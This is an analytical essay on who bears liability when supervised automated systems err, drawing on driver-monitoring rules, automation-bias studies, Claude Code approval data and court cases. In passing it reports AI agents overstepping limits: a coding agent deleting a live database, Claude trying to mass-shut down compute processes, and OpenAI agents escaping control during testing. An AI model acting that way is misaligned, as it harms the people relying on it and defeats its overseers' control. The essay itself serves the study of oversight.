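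Product liability law offers another route, though a narrow one. If the agent was defective, the property company may be able to take over the neighbour's claim against the provider, because the furniture was for private use. The EU directive wouldn't apply if the crew had thrown out a shop's stock.

Bertolini is not very worried that weak recourse would reduce safety, arguing that reputation and safety regulation do more than liability to make products safe. Herbosch gives liability a bigger role, because buyers who can't judge an agent's weaknesses can't reward the provider that fixes them. Herbosch's argument is stronger for agents, because the patchy records that Staufer and colleagues found give most buyers little information to judge them by.

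Bertolini is more convincing on why businesses make better claimants than the victims do. Shops in the EU already have to remedy faulty goods they sell and can then claim from their suppliers. A business that meets the same fault repeatedly can combine its claims, and insurers could combine claims on a larger scale. Suppose a faulty update causes the agents of 400 companies to make the same booking error, and each company has to pay an outsider €3,000. If a lawsuit against the provider costs €50,000, no company will sue alone. An insurer that covers 150 of them has paid out €450,000, so it has a strong reason to sue.

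## Whether a person who only watches can step in in time

When a company or its insurer sues an agent's provider, the provider will usually reply that a clerk was watching and should have caught the mistake. Whether that reply is fair depends on how well people catch mistakes while watching, and the first two views disagree about that.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, a person can only intervene if they understand that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. The framework distinguishes handover, where a human takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where the human has to notice that the system is doing something wrong. A Level 3 driver mostly has to deal with handovers, which the car announces with a takeover request. A DCAS driver also has to detect errors,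 as does a clerk who watches an agent pay suppliers. If a car fails to recognise a cyclist, it can't warn the driver, because it hasn't detected the danger.

### How an assisted car checks its driver

Under UN Regulation 171, DCAS can only become active if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car is able to monitor them. From then on the car checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, which it works out from the eyes and sometimes from the position of the head. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. UNECE sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h and doesn't look back:

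| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Display a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well |
| 8 seconds | Make the request more intense, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and the speed, immediately |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a safe stop |

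Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip straight to a later step. Drivers who let go of the wheel get more time. The car must ask them to take hold again after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. Ten seconds after that, it must add a sound or vibration. It must begin stopping within another ten seconds, which is no later than 25 to 30 seconds after the driver let go. These are the original 2024 rules. Where the later extension permits hands-off driving on motorways, the driver's eyes become the main evidence that anybody is supervising. If a driver's inattention forces the car to begin more than one such stop, the manufacturer must block the system until the driver next starts the car.

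At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres before the first of these warnings has to appear, and about 650 metres before it has to begin stopping. In a town at 50 km/h, it travels about 70 metres in the first five seconds, which is enough to pass through a junction.

Shortly before the vote on the regulation, Mütze (2024) argued in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that five seconds was too long to let drivers look away from the road. In a 2006 study of everyday driving, glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's own rules on distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, so the limit is looser for cars that encourage distraction than for cars in general. Mütze asked for 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but UNECE kept five.

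The two-second figure comes from drivers who were doing their own steering, for whom a long glance away is dangerous partly because the car may drift. DCAS keeps the car in its lane, so the same glance probably matters less for most of a journey, though it is just as dangerous when somebody steps into the road. The new deadlines are also far stricter than the old ones. The older rules didn't require any check on the driver's eyes, and Mütze calculates that a driver could keep both hands off the wheel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the system switched itself off.

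Attention warnings would not have saved the cyclist at the junction, because the driver in that example was already watching. Even a driver who had just looked down at a phone would have had no warning until long after the collision. The warnings are worth having because they can end a long lapse in attention, but they work too slowly to help a driver who looks away at the wrong moment.

Driver monitoring is meant to counter the risk that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, or even mistake it for fully automated driving. But UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera can detect whether drivers are looking at the road, but not whether they are thinking about something else.

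Manufacturers must also design DCAS so that drivers can control whatever the car does, even when something fails, allowing for the time people need to react. Where possible, the car must inform the driver at least three seconds before it starts a manoeuvre by itself. To keep the car controllable, manufacturers can limit how hard the system can steer, which works well against a sudden swerve because the driver can feel and resist it. It is harder to protect against an omission, such as the car not braking when it should, because the driver has nothing to resist and loses some of the time for reacting before noticing the problem.

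### Drivers who look at the obstacle and hit it

In a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and some received reminders when their attention lapsed. The paper reports outcomes for 76 drivers, of whom 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

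According to the researchers, these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. That was reasonable after thirty minutes of faultless driving, and by the time the drivers understood that the car wasn't going to react, it was too late. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as their designers intended. This is good evidence that attention warnings help with both, and equally good evidence that doing both isn't enough to ensure that a driver steps in in time.

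The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence about today's roads. People on a test track may assume the organisers won't let them get hurt. Plenty of drivers would run over a garbage bag without much alarm, and a car with DCAS must now also have automatic emergency braking, which should brake for some of the stationary cars. But emergency braking also gives drivers one more reason to expect the car to prevent a crash. I would be surprised if the effect had disappeared, though 28% can't be taken as the rate at which DCAS drivers fail today.

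The 21 of 76 drivers who crashed in this way were doing everything that the manual and the monitoring system ask for. A lapse that happens to more than a quarter of attentive drivers under the same conditions is poor evidence of carelessness. A supporter of the first view can reply that the other 55 did not crash in this way, and that the law may expect of everyone what most people manage. That would be persuasive if the 21 had been careless. The result therefore fits poorly with the German presumption that the driver was at fault, because "I was looking straight at it" sounds like an admission of fault to a court that doesn't know about this research.

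Most drivers are less attentive than the ones who got reminders on the test track. Mütze summarises several American studies of people using assistance on ordinary roads. In one, drivers who were used to assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In another, the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Some of this may be sensible, since people tend to switch assistance on when the road is easy, which is also when they would risk looking at a phone. But the increase over time is what one would expect if drivers learn from experience that nothing happens.

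More recent evidence covers drivers' trust much better than their reactions. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025), which the international motoring federation FIA commissioned, includes a European survey with almost 13,500 responses. The survey concentrates on two simpler systems that DCAS combines and extends. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, got an average trust score of 3.76, and 69% of drivers said they used it often or always. Lane-keeping assistance scored 2.80, and nearly a third of drivers switched it off. Drivers were particularly unhappy with it on country roads and in bad weather.

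So drivers trust and use the system that works well and switch off the one that doesn't. This fits the first half of UNECE's warning, that better systems earn more trust. The survey can't confirm the second half because it didn't measure whether people who trusted cruise control looked at the road less. MdynamiX mostly treats more trust and more use as good for safety, which is right for a system that only brakes in an emergency. More trust could easily make a system less safe if its safety depends on somebody doubting it. The same assessment lists reliable driver readiness among the unsolved problems for the next phase of DCAS.

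The two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated show that supervision fails outside the laboratory, but crash investigations can't show how often.

### People who approve an agent's actions

The largest body of evidence on AI agents is about people who approve actions one at a time. On both of the first two views, these people answer for their mistakes because they decide before anything happens. They ought to do much better than people who only watch. Their main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

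Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, by default it showed a permission prompt and waited for the user's approval before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

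To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

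These numbers call for a little caution. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so a poor result for humans suited the company. The testers were working on somebody else's project, in an environment they would never see again, and people may take more care with their own files. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click quickly see more of them. Still, people would have to be several times as careful with real work for the result to be reassuring. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the product, noted that the automated check had missed 11% of the commands but accepted the point about humans, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real".

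In the invented payment-agent example, a clerk performing at the testers' average rate would prevent about €27,000 of losses a year, at a salary cost of €60,000. This clerk would be approving every payment, with the agent waiting for each answer.

This is a problem for the second view as well as the first, since both depend on approval being real control. Somebody who has approved fifty harmless commands and then approves a dangerous one has much the same problem as a driver who has watched the car steer faultlessly for half an hour. If people in general can't keep checking properly, it is hard to see why a click should count as control. Someone who holds the second view could respond by considering how many approvals the person had to give and how long they had for each one, though that would make the view less simple.

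People review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans are probably matters of taste rather than caught errors, but the rate does show that people read plans. Plans come up rarely, are written in ordinary language, and cover things the user has an opinion about, unlike the fortieth file command of the afternoon.

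### What experienced users do instead

Many users remove some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. An agent used this way may still be classed as assisted, but in practice it is monitored, or delegated if the user has stepped away.

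An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how this changes with experience. According to The Decoder, new users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. In the longest sessions, the agent worked for more than forty minutes without stopping, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

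Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is probably the best evidence so far for the first view. The experienced users have chosen to watch, and they intervene more often than drivers do in normal traffic. They have also had hundreds of sessions to learn what the agent gets wrong.

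But these figures don't show what share of the agent's serious mistakes users stopped, or how many interruptions came too late. Some of the increase in interruptions is almost inevitable, because a user who no longer reviews each command can object only by interrupting. And as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges, the product required manual approval by default, so part of the shift may only mean that people who always wanted the agent to work more independently eventually found the setting.

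Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles a developer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when necessary, but reviews work that affects other teams, such as comments on a colleague's code, piece by piece. Kai is one satisfied customer in a promotional article, but this division seems sensible. It also means that for most of the working day Kai isn't a passive monitor like a DCAS driver, who would be breaking the rules by checking in only when necessary.

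### When an alarm calls the person in

Some of the difficulty goes away if the system can signal when the human needs to pay attention. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested people in a job of this kind. They recruited 274 participants online, and each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

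A simulated AI assistant helped by blocking unsafe actions. It left some participants all six options and others four, two or one. The safe action was always among them, except in the last round, when the researchers made every action end in a crash. Participants with one option made significantly better decisions than everyone else, but the computer had in effect made the decision for them. Participants with two options did no better than those with six. Apparently they could rule out the worst actions themselves but struggled to choose between the plausible ones.

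After the crash in the last round, participants who had been given only one option felt less responsible for it than the others did. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to what happened. But they considered the developer no more or less responsible than the others did. They could in principle have refused the option, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues, who call such an option a pseudo-choice, suspect participants rarely refused because refusing wouldn't have solved the problem.

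The participants were beginners with nothing at stake, and how responsible people feel doesn't determine how responsible they are. But the experiment is still a useful warning about interfaces. A provider could reduce a clerk's mistakes by offering only the payment that the software rates as safe, with a button marked "approve". If the software is wrong, the clerk will have approved the payment without deciding anything, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. A court could learn very little about who was in control from the record of the click alone.

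The task in the experiment was also easier than most supervision. The alarm went off every time, so participants never had to notice a problem themselves. This is closer to a Level 3 takeover request than to watching for a cyclist the system has missed, and someone who does well in the experiment might still fail to spot the cyclist at a junction.

### Why incident counts can't settle it

Real accidents are another source of evidence, besides tests with paid volunteers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm between 2016 and September 2026, and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told American investors about their risks. Their coding instructions also include a question about supervision: who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed?

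The possible answers correspond closely to the modes of an AI agent. In the first, nobody reviewed the act or could stop it. In the second, the system acted by itself while a person monitored it and could intervene. In the third, a person approved each case before it took effect. Two other categories cover systems that a person uses as a tool and cases where the reports are unclear. The paper is about what companies disclose, and it doesn't report how many of the 1,901 incidents fall into each category.

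The shares alone couldn't show whether watching works, because they also depend on how often people use each mode. Suppose that 60 out of 100 incidents happened while somebody was watching and 40 while nobody was. If watched agents had carried out six million tasks and unwatched agents one million, the watched agents would have caused 10 incidents per million tasks and the unwatched ones 40, so supervision would look four times safer. If the two volumes were swapped, the rates would be 60 and about 7, and supervision would look nine times more dangerous.

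Even the correct rates could be misleading. Companies presumably assign people to watch the agents that worry them most, so watched agents may cause more harm because they do riskier work. The databases also leave out cases where the watcher succeeded, because when a clerk stops a bad payment, there is no incident to record. Allmendinger and colleagues rely largely on incidents that journalists noticed. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the sample, so it will rarely include an error that an employee found and quietly reversed.

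The supervision question has two more problems. To put an incident in the monitored category, a coder has to decide that the person "could intervene", which is what the two sides dispute when a driver has only half a second. Under the instructions, the person harmed also never counts as the human in the loop. This makes sense for a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis, but it excludes supervisors who are themselves the victims, such as a DCAS driver who hits a barrier or a company whose own agent pays a fraudster. A useful study would need the number of errors the systems made, including those people caught, and the time each person had to intervene. Companies that run agents could collect this from their logs far more easily than anyone could reconstruct it from the news.

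### Watching a road and watching an agent

Without such a study, the best evidence on people who only watch still comes from driving. How much of it applies to agents depends on how similar supervising an agent is to supervising a car.

The clearest advantage that a person watching an agent has over a driver is time. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second and can't stop in the middle of a junction while the driver thinks, but an agent usually can wait. If the company sets its payment agent to hold every transfer to a new account until the evening, the clerk has hours to find the one that went wrong, and the delay does little harm beyond annoying a supplier. When a clerk has only two seconds to step in, that is largely because of how somebody configured the software, whereas the driver's half-second is set by traffic.

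This advantage disappears if the agent acts at full speed, because software can do great damage with one instruction. The coding agent at PocketOS removed the company's live database with a single deletion. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units at once, before an automated check stopped it. A driver gets at least some warning from the shape of the road, but no watcher could have read that command, understood it and reacted before it ran.

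Most people who watch agents also have a harder task than a driver, who watches one scene and has practised reading it for years. The payment agent in the invented example makes 100,000 payments a year, or one every 72 seconds over 2,000 working hours. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk will see an error about every 20 hours, or two and a half working days. If the clerk watches four such agents, a payment comes every 18 seconds and an error about every five hours, still among roughly a thousand correct payments. The testers' performance fell after 50 prompts, which suggests that the clerk would be checking poorly by the thousandth payment.

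Errors are also harder to recognise. A driver can recognise a cyclist by sight, but a fraudster's account number looks like any other. To spot the error, the clerk has to check the number against the supplier's record, and perhaps telephone the supplier. A clerk who only watches the screen can concentrate fully and still have no chance of noticing. The test-track drivers were better off, because the obstacle was in plain view. The clerk's problem is easier to fix, though, because the software can compare account numbers and highlight a change, while a car can't highlight an obstacle it hasn't detected.

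Drivers find out within seconds whether they were right to trust the car. A clerk may only learn about a bad payment weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, or never, if the complaint goes to another department. So clerks have fewer chances than drivers to learn when to be suspicious. The experienced Claude Code users, unlike clerks, can see fairly quickly that something is wrong when a program doesn't run. This may be part of the reason they can rely on interrupting the agent instead of approving each step, so accounts departments probably shouldn't copy their habits.

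Some of an agent's harm can be undone. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, and a company can sometimes get a payment back. Gaube and colleagues' idea of oversight includes reviewing a system's results over days or weeks and changing the system before it does more harm. For reversible actions, this kind of review may well be a better use of the clerk's time than live monitoring. An hour each morning with the thirty payments that look most unusual would leave time to open the supplier records, which eight hours of watching a moving list would not.

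When an action can't be reversed, checking it the next morning is useless and watching it live isn't much better. A human needs to approve such actions beforehand, and there must be few enough of them that each one gets proper attention. The same agent can take both reversible and irreversible actions in one afternoon, so a court may need to ask whether the supervisor could have stepped in on the particular action, rather than in general. If a clerk misses the €40,000 transfer at ten o'clock and discovers it at noon, the bank may still be able to freeze the money before the fraudster withdraws it. But if the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, the clerk can't get them back even by noticing within seconds.

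## How courts have divided blame between supervisor and system

Hardly any court has had to decide whether a supervisor could have intervened in a particular action by the system. The closest cases so far involve an Uber test car and several Teslas in the United States, an airline's chatbot in Canada, and Google's search summaries in Germany. In each, someone argued that a person should have caught the system's error.

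### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary, but she was looking down until just before the impact. Htin recounts that she was streaming the talent show *The Voice*. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages.

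The NTSB reported in 2019 that both the driver and the company had failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but held off braking for another second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

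The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

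The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

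Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who absolved the failures of the automation. This describes the prosecution fairly but fits the whole outcome less well, since Uber paid the family and investigators severely criticised the company. But because of the settlement and Vasquez's plea, no court decided how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

The case against Vasquez is also stronger than it first looks, because the investigators thought that watching the road would have prevented the crash. The case is therefore poor evidence about a supervisor who pays attention and still can't react in time. But it applies fairly directly to a clerk monitoring an AI agent, because Vasquez was an employee whose job was to watch.

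### Juries and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla won the early trials over Autopilot, its older Level 2 system. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose car had swerved into a kerb, and jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly. In October 2023, another Californian jury cleared the company over a crash that killed the driver. The two sides in that case disagreed about whether Autopilot had been on.

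*Benavides v. Tesla* had a different outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

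Tesla had an unusually strong argument that the driver, McGee, had failed to supervise the car. He wasn't looking at the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla also argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged this kind of trust. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The lawyers also objected that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla had said it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert working for the victims then recovered it.

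In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation figures cover only Tesla's share. The jury put the full losses at about $129 million, but under Florida law a defendant normally pays only its own percentage. McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant. His failure to supervise reduced the compensation they could claim from Tesla by about $86 million, regardless of how much he had been able to pay them.

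In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, which doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court in July to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If that means three times the $42.6 million in compensatory damages Tesla owes, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

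The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash between the driver and Tesla, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company can be the smaller cause of an accident and still have behaved very badly, though whether Tesla did is a separate dispute.

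The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies object that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to install features that aren't standard in the industry. This objection seems stronger, because a jury that knows how one crash happened can always think of a device that would have prevented it. But it is weaker against the complaint about unsuitable roads, because a manufacturer that sells a system for certain roads is already best placed to stop it from running on others.

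If the verdict stands, it will show that a jury may put part of the blame on the maker of a Level 2 system even when the driver was plainly careless. That goes further than the first view allows, but not nearly as far as the second, under which Tesla might have been liable for the whole of a crash that happened while its computer was steering.

### No European equivalent yet

There seems to be no published European judgment that weighs a driver's failure to supervise against a fault in the assistance system. One likely reason, at least in Germany, is that the keeper's insurer pays the victim and may then settle with the manufacturer privately or drop the matter.

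*Benavides* is a poor guide to what a European court would order. A jury set the damages, whereas in Germany professional judges decide such claims. More than four-fifths of the total is punitive damages, which German courts don't award. They also award much less for pain and grief than American juries do.

A manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims more under EU product liability rules, because a driver's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective car owes them. On the jury's figures, it would owe the full $129 million. The victims would first have to prove a defect under European law, and we can't tell from the Florida verdict whether they would succeed.

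### An airline's chatbot

The cases about AI output involve people who weren't hired or licensed to supervise anything. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's rules didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

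Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said that customers had no reason to think one part of a company's website was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

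The case is better known for the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." The tribunal used those words to summarise what Air Canada's defence amounted to, and rejected the idea as remarkable, though Schneier attributes the words to the airline. The argument about the link matters more for somebody supervising an AI agent, because it is a small version of "the user should have checked". However, this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and with so little money at stake neither side had much reason to argue the point at length.

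### Google's search summaries

The most detailed judicial answer to that argument is a judgment of Munich's Regional Court I, dated 28 May 2026 and reported in the press in June (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and its subsidiary had sued Google over the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

In January 2026, a search for the publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary beginning with "Yes". The summary associated the publishers with subscription traps and with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the most prominently cited source was a law firm's warning that didn't concern the publishers.

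The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the AI had organised and evaluated the material in its own words and added claims that appeared nowhere in the sources. It held Google responsible for the result because only Google could influence the algorithms. Google had argued that its summaries only passed on what other people had written. German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for such material only after somebody has told it about an obvious violation.

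Google also argued that sensible users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that users may be able to check, but held that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused just because further research could disprove it. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, since many people read the headline and never turn to the article inside. The summary read as a complete answer and didn't indicate that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

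The court also considered what would happen to the publishers if Google were responsible only for obvious violations. They couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google didn't have to act either, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that took some research to disprove. Someone harmed by an AI agent could face the same problem if the provider blamed the supervisor and the supervisor had done nothing wrong.

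The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a quick provisional order, and got most of it. Google must not repeat the statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It doesn't have to pay compensation. The legal basis for the injunction doesn't require fault, whereas a claim for damages ordinarily would.

The judges also left open whether Google's duty to check should begin only once somebody complains. They didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and, by their account, a similar summary appeared eight days later. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose statement the summary is. That may well be right, since no company can have a person read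 every summary in advance.

Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, and no decision on an appeal has been reported so far.

### Whose output is it?

A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich decision. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI answers, which recommended cheaper imitations of its branded scents. The court held that Google wasn't using the trademarks for its own advertising. It reasoned that users would understand the answers as a summary of other websites, and that links supported each statement.

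Grünecker sees two competing ideas about search engines in the decisions and finds the Berlin court's closer to how AI search works in practice. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the decisions can be reconciled, because both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or like the company's own statement. SKW Schwarz has the better argument, since the Berlin answers largely matched their sources while the worst claims in Munich had no source at all, and the two courts applied different areas of law.

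Other German courts have been moving toward Munich's position. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted this kind of liability in principle, a Hamburg decision about something a chatbot made up, and a decision by the higher regional court in Hamm based on unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so that court may rule on the question. Vetrugno calls the pattern "convergence", which slightly overstates the agreement given what happened in Berlin.

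An earlier Munich case comes closer to the question of who controlled the system. The music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because its chatbot reproduced song lyrics. In LG München I (2025), the court held that the operators of a language model answer for infringing output because they have *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. Control can pass to a user who deliberately provokes the output, but not to one who types a simple request. An appeal is before Munich's higher regional court.

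This rule looks like a workable version of "liability follows control". It transfers responsibility to users for something they did, rather than for failing to notice something. Under the same rule, a clerk supervising a payment agent would be responsible for tricking it into a payment, but not simply for watching a bad one go through. However, copyright law doesn't require users to supervise the chatbot, whereas the clerk's employer pays the clerk to supervise the agent.

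### What the human's failure changed

The table compares the main cases by what happened to the person who might have caught the error.

| Case | Who could have checked | Effect on that person | Effect on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | An employee paid to watch | Convicted of endangerment; probation | No criminal charge; settled with the family | Closed |
| *Benavides* | A driver required to supervise | 67% of the responsibility | 33% of the responsibility, plus punitive damages | Appeal pending |
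| *Moffatt* | The customer, by following a link | None; he won | Compensation | Closed |
| Google in Munich | Search users, by reading the sources | None | Injunction, no compensation | Google announced an appeal |

The criminal case was the only one in which the human took all the blame. In a similar case in California, a driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after their Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. The driver received probation in 2023. Prosecutors don't have to divide blame into percentages, whereas a civil court can hold both the human and the company responsible. But the early Californian verdicts show that a warning can defeat a civil claim.

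How much of the blame the human bears seems to depend heavily on whether they had a duty to supervise. McGee had that duty, and it sharply reduced what Tesla owed. Moffatt and Google's users could have checked the answers they were given but had no duty to, and the courts did not reduce the companies' liability. In Google's case the people harmed were the publishers, and it would have been odd to make them bear the consequences of users' failure to click on a link.

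A clerk who agrees to monitor an agent resembles McGee and Vasquez more than Moffatt. The Google ruling therefore shouldn't be read to mean that human supervision of agents never affects liability. An outsider harmed by the agent has a good argument from the Munich and British Columbia rulings that the company can't avoid liability by pointing to the opportunity to check. When the company then sues the provider, the provider has a good argument from *Benavides* that the clerk's inattention should reduce what it owes.

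None of these cases shows how a court would treat a supervisor who was watching properly. McGee was under his dashboard and Vasquez was looking down, so neither the jury nor the prosecutor had to consider a driver who sees the obstacle and still expects the car to brake. The AI cases don't settle the dispute between the second and third views either. Google both built its summaries and showed them to the public. Air Canada used a chatbot, but nobody asked the tribunal whether the software's supplier should pay instead.

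### California's suit against OpenAI

In a pending American case, the developer was also responsible for supervising its agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

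California's two main legal claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving the public about safety, and that its practices are a public nuisance, roughly a danger to the whole community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

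California also wants OpenAI to restore money that others lost and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each time counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000. A court might count violations very differently, for instance by the number of people misled, but OpenAI probably has most reason to fear the order to change its practices.

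OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence to the charge of testing without enough oversight. If anything, it suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that its precautions were as good as anyone knew how to make them.

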